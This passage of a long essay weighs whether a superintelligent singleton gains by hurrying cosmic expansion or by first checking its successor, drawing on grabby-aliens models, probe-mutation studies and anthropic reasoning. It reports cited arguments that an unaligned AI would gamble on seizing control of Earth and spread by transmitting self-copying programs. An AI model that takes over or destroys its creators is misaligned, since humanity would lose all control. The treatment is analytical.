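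Naudé seems aware of the problem. In a footnote to his argument for colonizing, he cites a warning by Seth Baum and co-authors that aliens might attack humanity pre-emptively if it seemed to be expanding rapidly. He repeats the warning in his conclusion, alongside his advice to grow rich enough to expand into the galaxy. Following both is hard unless one can expand inconspicuously.

The physicist Adrian Kent argues that if habitable places are far apart and hard to find, a typical species does best to stay out of the competition by being inconspicuous, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Interstellar Predation Could Explain Fermi Paradox* (2011). But hiding for a long time is difficult. *Fermi's paradox hermit hypothesis* (2024) notes that an ordinary civilization produces visible signs such as city lights simply by growing, and concludes that only a singleton or some other form of total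 social control could suppress them for long enough. A lone superintelligence is a singleton, so it has the option of hiding for a long time, which a divided civilization lacks.

Miller's later work with Alexey Turchin, *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (Miller and avturchin, 2025), also deals directly with superintelligence but takes the opposite view of hiding. It calls fear of a dark forest "very likely misplaced", because Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years and anyone able to harm us almost certainly knows about those signs. That is a good argument about nearby aliens, but the light carrying the signs hasn't yet reached anyone a billion light years away. Aliens who know that Earth has life may also not know that it has a superintelligence.

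There is a way to expand without giving others much notice, which is to travel very fast. Light from the launch reaches a civilization at distance *x* before the probes do. If the probes travel at a fraction *f* of light speed and one ignores the expansion of space, the warning in years is

*x* (1/*f* − 1),

with *x* in light years. At a distance of a billion light years, probes travelling at half the speed of light give a billion years' warning. At 80% of light speed the warning falls to 250 million years, and at 99% to about 10 million.

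A civilization could shorten the warning further by leaving the stars it settles looking natural for a while. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests delaying Dyson swarms by years or decades, so that the visible signs of expansion lag behind its real frontier. This could work between neighbouring stars, because a probe travelling ten light years at 99% of light speed arrives only about five weeks after the light from its launch.

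A superintelligence sending probes a billion light years at 99% of light speed would have to keep its home galaxy looking natural for about 10 million years to avoid warning rivals there. At Bostrom's rate of a billionth per year, the wasted starlight would amount to about 1% of that galaxy's value, or about a quarter if the probes travelled at 80% of light speed. The launch would also be hard to hide, since Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm captures a third of the Sun's output.

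A singleton that fears attack has a reason to travel faster, but no similar reason to leave earlier. It can stay quiet at home while it checks its successor, and a later departure doesn't make the probes easier to see. Fear of a dark forest therefore leads to much the same plan as the case for patience.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, Aaronson points out that explanations of the empty sky like the dark forest fail if there are a million very different civilizations, because they won't all hide. A singleton would still have a reason to hide if only some of them were dangerous. But if some civilizations expand anyway, its silence won't stop them from taking the galaxies around it.

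### Losing galaxies or losing everything

These arguments mix two fears. A singleton might fear that others will take territory it could have had, or that they will take what it already holds. The two fears justify skipping different amounts of checking.

If the superintelligence fears only for its future territory, it would lose only some of its galaxies by delaying. Suppose competition made the loss from the thousand-year check a hundred times larger than Ord's estimate (an invented multiplier, since the real one depends on how far away the rivals are). The loss would still be only one part in 50,000, and the check would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a self-inflicted catastrophe by more than that.

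If the singleton would lose everything either way, being overrun is as bad as a self-inflicted catastrophe, and it can compare the two probabilities directly. The case for haste then depends on how much a thousand-year delay raises the chance that a rival overruns it.

Suppose a conqueror is certain to arrive at a random moment in the next 500 million years, and the singleton will survive only if it has finished preparing by then. An extra thousand years of preparation adds a 1 in 500,000 chance of being caught too early, which is a small risk to take for a sound successor. If the conqueror were certain to arrive within a million years, the added risk would be 1 in 1,000, and the singleton would have to think harder about which checks to keep.

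Even this example overstates the case for haste, because it assumes that the singleton can't defend itself until the checking is finished. It could build telescopes and defences while it checks. If it saw a rival that had set out from a billion light years away at 99% of light speed, it would have about 10 million years before the first probes arrived, far longer than the thousand-year check. A visible rival would give less than a thousand years' warning only if it had started within about 99,000 light years, or had come from further away at a speed even closer to that of light. A rival that concealed its expansion might give no warning.

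It is unclear whether any defence would hold, or whether an attacker could take a well-defended galaxy. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* cites Korhonen, who analysed possible interstellar wars and found them unlikely. If conquest is possible, though, the singleton needs its successor to be reliable as well as early, because a flawed successor could turn on it with the same technology an alien attacker would use, and from much closer.

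### A superintelligence that wants the stars anyway

Most authors who discuss a superintelligence directly give it a simpler reason to hurry, the desire for resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. In its online supplement, the page *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* includes a parable by Soares in which an AI consumes Earth and then spreads at close to the speed of light, capturing the stars of young alien civilizations before they can develop. Fear of these aliens plays no part in the AI's expansion.

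Stronger aliens do appear elsewhere. The supplement's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* mentions that the AI might meet aliens after hundreds of millions of years. In Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a misaligned AI ruins the reachable universe up to the "boundaries defended by distant alien superintelligences". This suggests rivals who would limit the AI's territory rather than take all of it. The AI would have a reason to reach the boundary early, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue on these pages that it would skip safety checks to do so.

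Miller and avturchin come closer to addressing the trade between safety and speed. They expect an unaligned superintelligence to expand as fast as it can, perhaps by radioing aliens a malicious program that makes their computers run a copy of the superintelligence. They also argue that an AI would accept a greater risk of being destroyed while trying to seize control of Earth if it could expand faster afterwards.

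One can write this as a comparison between *U*, what the AI expects if it doesn't try, and *V*, what it expects if it tries and succeeds. If failure leaves it with nothing, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of failure is less than

1 − *U* / *V*.

If success is worth twice as much as not trying, the AI should accept up to a 50% chance of failure. If faster expansion doubles the value of success again, it should accept up to 75%.

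A singleton, by contrast, has already taken control. If it doesn't launch this year, it can launch after the check and still get nearly all of *V*, so the extra risk it should accept is close to zero. The enormous value of the universe can justify a gamble when the alternative is to get none of it, but the singleton would still get almost all of it by waiting a thousand years.

In Miller and avturchin's proposal, aliens give the AI a reason to be careful. Humanity would broadcast a warning about the AI it may soon build, so that aliens know not to run programs sent from Earth. The warning would slow the AI's expansion and make a takeover less attractive. The AI would also be unsure who was listening and how they would treat an AI that had destroyed its creators.

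A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* objects that the message would need far too much energy and would almost certainly reach nobody. The reply is that the message is mainly meant to influence the AI at home, much as someone attacked in their room might shout out of an open window without knowing whether the police are outside. If the message went to the Andromeda galaxy, the AI would have to wait about five million years to find out whether anyone there had answered.

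## The argument that fast expanders inherit the universe

Unlike the earlier arguments for haste, this one doesn't depend on what a civilization wants or fears. If many groups expand at different speeds, the fastest and their descendants will eventually hold most of the settled universe.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how colonists at the front of such an expansion would have to behave. In his model, "seeds" land at "oases", which are stars or other places with usable resources. Each seed grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Colonists choose how long to stay, how many seeds to send, how far and how fast the seeds fly, and how well they withstand the trip.

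Hanson makes four main assumptions. Colonists' values vary or can mutate, and each colony acts on its own values. Other waves of colonization start far enough away that selection has time to work. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it.

### What the frontier rewards

Suppose a colony stays for *s* years and builds up resources *R*(*s*), after paying for its launch equipment. Each seed costs *C*, and the colony must launch *A*(*x*) seeds for one to survive a flight of *x* light years. The average number that arrive is

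*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*(*x*)).

If the seeds travel at speed *v*, the frontier advances at an average speed of

*w* = *x* / (*s* + *x*/*v*).

Selection favours the highest *w* that keeps *G* at 1 or more. If an average of three seeds from each colony survived, some colony could send fewer seeds sooner, or send them further, and its descendants would pull ahead. Selection keeps pushing this way until an average of only one seed per colony survives. Colonies at the frontier therefore grow enormously at every stop and lose nearly all of that growth in flight.

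Durable seeds are therefore extremely valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, and the danger per light year is constant, halving that danger lets one in a million survive. A colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each of the more durable seeds.

Such colonists wait before leaving. If the danger per light year is constant, the frontier moves fastest when each colony stays until its current growth rate has fallen to its average rate since landing, counting growth from the resources needed to make one seed. While growth is still speeding up, the current rate is above that average, so waiting longer makes the frontier move faster. Hanson concludes that colonists with the values selection favours would not leave our solar system until economic growth here had slowed down.

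When a colony is ready to launch, it puts almost all its resources into seeds and sends nearly all of them at once. If the launch slows growth at home, those who stay behind also want to leave as soon as possible. Colonists ignore resources that take a long time to yield a return, such as the full output of a star. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

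He admits that slower colonists with different values might arrive later and use the trunks. If they started from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, they would reach less than half its volume, because volume is proportional to the cube of speed.

### Rare and fast against common and slow

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that aggressive expanders will control most resources. These are civilizations whose frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of their spacecraft, unlike those that spread only as their population grows. Most civilizations could stay at home without affecting the outcome, since they would hold almost none of the universe.

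In his model, each type's share of space depends on how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. Suppose one type expands at 50% of light speed and another at 1%, but the slow type is 100,000 times as common. The fast type is 50 times as fast, and 50³ is 125,000, so the two would share space about equally. This calculation leaves out how quickly each type puts new territory to use.

Accounting for the time a civilization needs to put new territory to use can change which one does best. Olson compares a civilization that expands at 52% of light speed and needs 100 million years to use new territory with one that expands at 50% and needs only 10 million. The faster one does better if it appears early, when there is plenty of empty space, but the slower one does better in a crowded universe.

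He also expects civilizations that give up powerful but dangerous technology to end up with an insignificant share. His example is of giving up a technology for good, which is different from a singleton checking its successor for a thousand years before launching it.

### Winners are not always examples to follow

A singleton has no competitors at home when it launches, but selection can still operate among separate civilizations, or among the singleton's own distant copies if they change and begin to compete.

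A review on the forum LessWrong, *the convergent path to the stars*, argues that a series of races and filters should narrow the range of values among those who shape spacefaring civilizations. A civilization that worries about doing harm might deliberate longer than one that doesn't, and so lose some territory. The singleton should therefore expect its neighbours to be somewhat less scrupulous than a random sample of civilizations.

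Even if fast expanders inherit the universe, that gives a lone superintelligence no reason to copy them. Buying lottery tickets is a bad investment, even though lottery winners hold all the prize money.

In a universe with 200 widely scattered singletons, half might try to launch immediately while the other half first spend a thousand years checking their successors. At Ord's rate, each careful singleton loses about one part in five million of its territory by waiting. If haste causes half of the first group to destroy themselves before launch, the careful group ends up with about twice as much space, so selection favours caution.

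The result is different if half of the hasty group launch flawed successors instead. A successor with the wrong goals can expand just as well as a sound one, so the hasty group ends up with very slightly more space. This is a success if measured only by the number of galaxies, but half of that space serves goals the group's founders would have rejected.

Olson mentions that aggressive expansion could begin by accident, when someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and without enough safeguards. Some of the singleton's neighbours may have started this way. The singleton has good reason to prepare for them, but becoming another such accident would be a total loss from its own point of view.

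Selection among civilizations is also weak because they arise independently, so none inherits its haste from an earlier winner. An advantage of one part in five million therefore does not compound, as it could over a long line of descendants.

### Two generations are not enough

A small advantage in competition among the singleton's copies could compound over enough generations. If a mutant starts as one copy in a million and produces 1% more descendants than the others in each generation, it needs about 1,400 generations to become as common as the original.

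A civilization that hops between stars five light years apart would go through 200 million generations to cross a billion light years, which is ample time for the selection Hanson describes to work. Sandberg replies that Hanson's colonists make short trips, whereas the long-range scheme Sandberg devised with Armstrong involves few generations. After two rounds of settlement, a mutant with a 1% advantage per round would be only 2% more common than at the start.

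Hanson's formula for frontier speed suggests that fast expanders would choose long flights anyway. If a colony needs 40 years to launch the next probes, a frontier that advances in five-light-year hops at 80% of light speed moves at only 11% of light speed overall. With hops of 2.5 million light years, it moves at almost 80%. So if probes can survive long flights, selection for speed favours long hops, and shortening the stops between them would then add almost no speed.

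A coasting probe slows relative to the comoving grid as space expands, so it has a reason to stop occasionally and speed up again. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong in which a probe launched at half the speed of light gets about 4 billion light years without stopping and 7.5 billion if it stops every billion years. At that rate, a line of probes could make about 150 stops before everything outside its own group of galaxies was out of reach. A 1% advantage at each stop would multiply the mutant's share by about four and a half, so a mutant that started as one copy in a million would still be very rare.

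### The price of carrying a purpose

The faithful copies are at a disadvantage because they have to pursue their maker's goals and follow its rules. A mutant whose only goal is to expand could spread faster than they do.

The handicap is probably tiny. A probe already needs shielding, an engine, and software to navigate, build factories and make more probes. Instructions for what to do with the territory afterwards would add very little mass. If they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would arrive less than a week late after ten billion light years. Even a slowdown of one part in a million would shrink the volume it could reach by only about three parts in a million.

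In a universe with unlimited room, even a slightly faster group would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the slower one and take everything beyond it. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space puts the remaining galaxies out of reach long before that happens. If dark energy fades and this horizon disappears, other civilizations might still block the faster group first.

Faithful copies can also devote as many resources to speed as the mutants do, putting off their maker's goals until no unclaimed galaxies are left. This takes patience that evolved colonists might not have, but a designer could build it into a probe. It also limits how much they use up, since they have no reason to consume a galaxy for more speed once there is nowhere left to go.

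A singleton can let its successor keep complicated goals without losing the race. But the copies must keep those goals for billions of years and stop racing when the time comes.

### Errors in the blueprint and errors in the tools

The dispute about mutating probes goes back to the 1980s. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead them to wipe out their makers or turn the whole galaxy into more probes. Frank Tipler accepted the danger but pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions.

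Computers offer some support for Tipler. Their memory leaks charge and needs constant refreshing, yet uncorrected errors are very rare. One simple way to correct errors is to keep three copies of every bit and use the majority value. If each copy has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability of about 3*p*². When *p* is one in a million, that is three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) also predicts that designed safeguards will work at least roughly as well as evolved ones.

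Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes how manufacturing errors can build up over generations of self-replicating probes, even if their software is perfect. A probe's machines build the next generation of machines, and because no machine cuts or welds with perfect accuracy, inaccurate tools can make even less accurate ones. Living cells face the same problem with ribosomes, which build proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. The errors settle at a stable level if accuracy is high enough, but below a certain threshold they grow until the system breaks down, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

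Kowald illustrates the breakdown with a toy model. A probe's working condition after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*,

and the time it takes to build the next one is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *k* sets the pace and *S*_d is the condition at which copying fails altogether. He supposes that each generation loses 5% of its function (*q* = 0.95), that copying fails at 10%, and that the first copy takes 500 years. The probes travel at 1% of light speed between stars five light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. After 45 generations they stop working, so they never get past 225 light years.

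The numbers are invented, and Kowald agrees that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the breakdown. He thinks they wouldn't bother, because quality checks take time and extra machinery, and designers who live for at most a few thousand years want results soon. They would choose a probe that copies itself quickly and eventually fails.

A superintelligence has no such lifespan, so Kowald's reason for trading accuracy for speed doesn't apply to it, but fear of rivals could give it another reason. A singleton that wanted its probes to multiply as fast as possible would face the same choice as Kowald's designers, and might make the same mistake.

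Long flights don't entirely avoid this problem, because one round of settlement can involve many rounds of copying. A 30-gram replicator would need about 35 doublings to grow into a million tonnes of machinery. If the newest machines always built the next ones, and Kowald's 5% loss applied at every doubling, the probes would fail during the second round of settlement. But all this machinery is in one place, where a factory can compare parts with a fixed standard and scrap the bad ones. The singleton could also practise the whole process at home before launching anything.

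*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that protecting the probe's "genetic" information removes the cumulative error catastrophe. That protection works for errors in the blueprint, but the errors Kowald describes can build up even if no bit in the computer changes, so the tools need their own checks.

Neither kind of check guarantees that a copy keeps its goals. A mind that learns for a billion years might come to interpret its original instructions differently, even if it has preserved every word. If those instructions were vague, more accurate copying would only spread the flaw more reliably.

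### Laws without police

On one planet, a government can send someone to stop a rogue colony. But suppose a copy 100 million light years away breaks the rules and starts expanding at 99% of light speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, the news takes 100 million years to reach home, and the rogue's probes could arrive only about a million years later. A force sent out at the same speed when the news arrived would meet the probes close to home, and by then the rogue would have spread in every other direction too.

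Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, think that if powerful groups in space tried to control weaker ones, the groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand massively to claim as many resources as possible. A copy that no longer shared the singleton's goals could do either. Messages can get home from only about the nearest eighth of the galaxies that fast probes reach, so the singleton would never hear about most rebellions.

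Neighbouring copies could police each other only if they agreed on the rules and on who had broken them. If they had drifted in different directions, each might think the other had gone rogue.

Sandberg therefore warns that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact. He thinks the universe's resources would be most valuable if used in the far future, and that using them up too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. A race among copies would encourage early use, because a copy that saved its resources might lose them to one that didn't.

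The simplest rule, and probably the most useful, would be for the singleton to assign every galaxy to a particular probe before launch, so that a probe gains nothing by reaching another's galaxy first. This would replace Hanson's rule that the first to land keeps the oasis, as long as the copies kept obeying the assignments.

Rules about rogue copies are harder to get right. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) uses predator-prey equations to study probes that mutate and begin to eat other probes. As a safeguard, designers could make probes recognize their own kind and leave them alone. But if the same program controls both recognition and the search for resources, one mutation might change both and produce a predator that feeds only on the original probes. The paper recommends keeping the two functions separate. It also notes that mutation may damage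 a "kill code" meant to shut mutants down.

*Slingshot Dynamics* offers a little reassurance, since predators with the same top speed as the probes would struggle to catch those that keep moving outward. But settled copies don't move, and they hold nearly everything the singleton wanted.

The table sets Hanson's conditions for a race, along with the many generations it needs, against what a singleton could do about each.

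| What the race needs | Inside a singleton's territory |
|---|---|
| Copies with different values | Happens if the design is flawed or goals drift; checking before launch can make it less likely |
| Copies that decide for themselves | Unavoidable between galaxies |
| No ownership of empty places | Avoidable if the singleton assigns targets and the copies respect them |
| Many generations | Few with long flights, millions with short hops |

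A singleton can't change the second condition, because no signal travels faster than light. It can influence the other three, but mostly before it launches its probes. If it skips that work because distant aliens may be racing, it may fill its own territory with competitors that share the same technology and start out much closer together. Olson expects a civilization that released several kinds of probe with competing goals to expand and use up resources very aggressively. A singleton could cause the same thing by accident if copies of a single probe design developed competing goals.

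## Whether rival expanders exist and how far away they are

Alien rivals can be a reason to hurry only if they exist and are close enough to matter. Astronomers have found no sign of any, so estimates of their distance rest on indirect evidence: the history of life on Earth, when humanity appeared in the history of the universe, and the lack of visible aliens itself.

The "grabby aliens" model uses all three. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines a grabby civilization as one that expands at a speed common to all such civilizations, visibly changes the space it holds, keeps new civilizations from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. Humanity doesn't yet meet this definition, but a singleton built on Earth could.

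### Hard steps

The model uses physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 suggestion that life has to pass through several very unlikely stages between dead matter and a technological civilization. A stage is a "hard step" if it would take, on average, far longer than the planet stays habitable.

If a step takes *a* years on average and the planet offers only *T* years, the chance of completing it in time is about *T*/*a*. A second step has to fit into whatever time the first one leaves. Averaging over all the possible dates of the first step gives a chance of *T*²/(2*a*₁*a*₂) for both. For *n* hard steps, the chance is about

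*P* = *T*^*n* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*_*n*).

Harder steps make a planet less likely to complete them all, but only the number of steps determines how quickly that chance grows with time. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them.

Cancer researchers use the same model. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. Any one cell almost never acquires them all in a person's lifetime, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, so one of them often does.

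On the few planets where every hard step succeeds in time, each step takes about *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, however difficult it is, where *T* is the time available and *n* is the number of hard steps. The time left over at the end has the same average length, so we can estimate *n* from Earth's history. Earth should be habitable to complex life for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years of the start, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible. The evidence is weak, because the two estimates differ by a factor of three and both come from Earth, the only planet we can check.

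### Why humanity looks early

About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If evolving a civilization takes six hard steps, staying habitable ten times as long as Earth makes a planet a million times as likely to produce one. So if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, almost all civilizations should appear in the very distant future.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. If there were six hard steps, humanity would be among about the earliest 11% of advanced life even if planets stayed habitable for only ten billion years.

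Their explanation is that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody will be able to evolve on those long-lived planets later. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space must therefore have arisen early, so humanity's arrival date is typical of such civilizations.

Planets around small stars may be uninhabitable, since flares may strip their atmospheres and many keep one side permanently facing their star. Hanson and colleagues answer that this objection works only if advanced life has to follow a path much like Earth's. Most of these problems might barely affect life on an ocean world, for example.

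A civilization that accidentally set off vacuum decay could also impose the deadline, without conquering anything. In this model, it would count as an expander that advances at the speed of light. A singleton couldn't protect its territory from the decay by settling it sooner.

### Three numbers to fit

In the model, the chance that a small region produces a grabby civilization by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)^*n*, until another civilization's frontier arrives and the chance drops to zero. The three free parameters are the power *n*, the constant *k* that sets the birth rate, and the expansion speed. The estimate of *n* comes from Earth's history, as above.

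Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate of grabby civilizations from today's date. They assume that if humanity becomes grabby, it will do so within about ten million years, and that this will be a typical time for a grabby civilization to be born. A very high birth rate would have filled the universe long ago, and a very low one would put most births much later than now, so the assumption fixes the rate to within about a factor of two. They argue that the method works even if humanity never expands, just as one can estimate a planet's gravity from how high one *could* jump, without jumping.

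In the model, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and their territories would look far larger than the full Moon. The estimate that they expand quickly is based on the fact that no one on Earth can see one.

Fast expanders give little warning, since their light arrives only shortly before their probes do. They have already taken almost every place from which they could be seen, so no new civilization evolves there to see them. Most new civilizations would therefore see an empty sky if expanders are fast, whereas an empty sky would be surprising if they are slow. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of light speed fit our empty sky badly, and conclude that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

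### How far away that puts the neighbours

With these parameters, each grabby civilization eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants would meet one after 200 million to 2 billion years. Many of these galaxies are small. The Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies in this count, so 100,000 galaxies contain about as many stars as a hundred Milky Ways.

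Hanson and colleagues use a density of about 70 million such galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is 3.26 billion light years). Dividing the number of galaxies in a territory by this density gives the territory's volume. The cube root of that volume is the rival distance, *D*, the typical distance between the origins of neighbouring expanders. *D* is roughly 370 million light years for the smallest territories and 2.5 billion for the largest.

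The same density implies about 38 billion galaxies in the reachable universe at its largest. A typical civilization would end up with between 1/380,000 and 1/1,300 of them. If the model is right, neighbours will stop the singleton's expansion long before it reaches the cosmic horizon, and it can expect only a tiny fraction of the galaxies counted by Ord and by Armstrong and Sandberg.

Some civilizations meet a neighbour much sooner than average. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of civilizations first meet a neighbour between 0.49 and 2.2 billion years after they are born, but one in a hundred does so within 19 million years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the middle half do so between 0.19 and 0.88 billion years after they are born, and one in a hundred does so in less than 6 million years. These figures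 include civilizations that could see a neighbour from the start, so a civilization that sees none probably has longer.

Quiet aliens, which don't expand or don't last, could be nearer. But with a power of six, we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. To expect one to be active there now, we would need a ratio above ten million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Such ratios would mean that civilizations at humanity's stage almost never expand. It is therefore hard to believe in an enemy at Proxima Centauri, as in Naudé's game, and still be very optimistic about humanity's future.

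All these numbers depend on the assumption that grabby civilizations arise, because nobody can fit a birth rate to today's date without it. The fit is therefore an estimate of how far away they are if they exist.

### Olson's model and the Self-Indication Assumption

Olson had already developed a similar model that did not use hard steps. In *Hail S. Jay Olson*, Hanson acknowledges that his group built its model without knowing of Olson's work, and that the two models fit the speed and the birth rate in nearly the same way.

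Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, ties the birth of expanders to the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of 4.5 to 6 billion years for evolution and a deduction for planets that a gamma-ray burst has recently sterilized. On this schedule humanity is only slightly early even if there are no expanders, so there is hardly a puzzle for a deadline to solve. The share of space that expanders have not yet reached is

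*g* = e^(−α*f*³*s*),

where α is the birth rate, *f* is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, and *s* measures how much past space and time was available for expanders to be born in.

The difficulty is that α could be almost anything. In his later work, Olson narrows it down with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you should favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. If two theories fit everything else equally well, but one predicts ten times as many observers in your situation, the SIA makes that theory ten times as likely as the other.

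*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) starts by giving every order of magnitude of α the same weight. Applying the SIA then shifts weight toward high birth rates, because they come with more civilizations like ours. But if α is too high, expanders will have taken nearly every galaxy by now, leaving nowhere for a civilization like ours to appear. Together, these two effects limit α to about three orders of magnitude, however wide the original range was. Averaging *g* over the resulting distribution leaves exactly half the universe untouched today, close to the grabby aliens model's figure.

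The chance that at least one expander is visible from Earth is then 1 − *f*³, and the average number visible is 1/*f*³ − 1. The table also shows how much of the universe life would eventually fill according to Olson's formula, even if a perfect search of the sky finds nobody.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Average number visible | Chance of at least one | Share of universe eventually filled after a perfect search finds none |
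|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 99.9% | 14% |
| 50% | 7 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 49% | 99% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 3% | 99.4% |

Under the SIA, a singleton that sees an empty sky and has fast engines should expect other expanders to exist. Olson is uneasy about drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. He calls the SIA the weakest link in the argument and cites the "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, in which a philosopher keeps favoring a heavily populated universe as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

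*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) applies the same reasoning to speed and survival. Slow expanders leave more room for civilizations like ours, so the SIA divides the probability of each speed by the cube of that speed. If you initially think the practical speed limit is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed, applying the SIA raises your confidence in the lower one to 99.9%.

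This seems to contradict Hanson's conclusion that expanders are fast, but both approaches treat the empty sky as evidence against slow expanders. They differ in their starting probabilities. Here, the empty sky counts against slow expanders because there should be so many of them to see. If a perfect search finds none, that evidence exactly cancels the initial advantage of slow expanders, and the odds of slow versus fast return to fifty-fifty.

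The SIA also lowers the estimated chance that a civilization at humanity's stage survives to expand, and no telescope observation can reverse that. This is no reason for a singleton to fear rivals less, because the SIA raises the estimated number of young civilizations enough to leave the estimated number of expanders the same.

### The case that nobody is there

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that an empty universe should surprise nobody. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of planets with life and the share of those where intelligence evolves. People tend to put in one best guess for each factor, as though they knew its value.

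A toy example shows how multiplying point estimates can mislead. Suppose the number of civilizations per star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

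The real uncertainty is much wider, especially about how life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues use their own ranges, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the failure to find aliens raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6% and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from considering only searches of nearby stars, and the high ends from assuming that a long-lived civilization would have settled the galaxy and that we would have noticed.

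A singleton cares about the reachable universe, which has less than a twentieth of the volume of the observable universe. By a rough calculation with the same ranges, using the smaller volume raises the 38% by only about one percentage point, because a factor of twenty is small compared with an uncertainty of many orders of magnitude.

The 38% depends mostly on the width of that uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If it were five orders of magnitude, the 38% would fall to about 1%. They use such a wide range because the origin of life may require a long molecule to form by chance, and the odds of that fall exponentially with its length. Still, the 38% mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the origin of life. It also covers only civilizations that exist around now, whereas a singleton has to consider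 any that will arise while its probes are in flight.

### Two ways to count observers

One calculation leaves a good chance that we are alone, while another predicts that half the universe is full. Most of the difference comes from the anthropic assumption, the rule for reasoning from one's own existence. The main alternative to the SIA is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which treats you as a random draw from a class of similar observers. It favours worlds in which your situation is typical of that class, however few such observers there are.

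In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook compares the self-indication assumption (SIA) with the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Starting from views about life similar to those of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, he finds that the SIA makes it almost certain that many grabby civilizations will arise in the part of the universe we can affect. The SSA makes it about 85% likely that none will, the opposite of Hanson's conclusion.

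The SSA result depends on whether planets around small stars can support advanced life. If they can, humanity's early arrival around a short-lived star is odd. Either those planets are uninhabitable after all, or grabby civilizations will soon impose a deadline after which no new advanced life can arise there. Cook's calculation mostly supports the first explanation, but if one is certain that such planets are habitable, only the second remains and rivals become likely. In a toy calculation in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the deadline effect is present but weak.

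Two of Cook's sample worlds show how much the distance between civilizations could vary. One fits the evidence best under both assumptions, although the SSA still gives more weight overall to worlds in which we are alone. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if they lived in the other, because their choices would affect much more there. The table compares both worlds with the estimates of Hanson and his co-authors. The spacings come from dividing the volume of the observable universe by the number of civilizations in it.

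| | Hanson and colleagues | Cook's best-fitting world | Cook's world with the most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | over 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Grabby civilizations per observable universe | not stated | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Rival distance *D* (light years) | 0.37 to 2.5 billion | about 4 billion | about 14 billion |
| What happens when | contact in 0.2 to 2 billion years | median first sighting in 1.5 billion years | median first sighting in 20 billion years |

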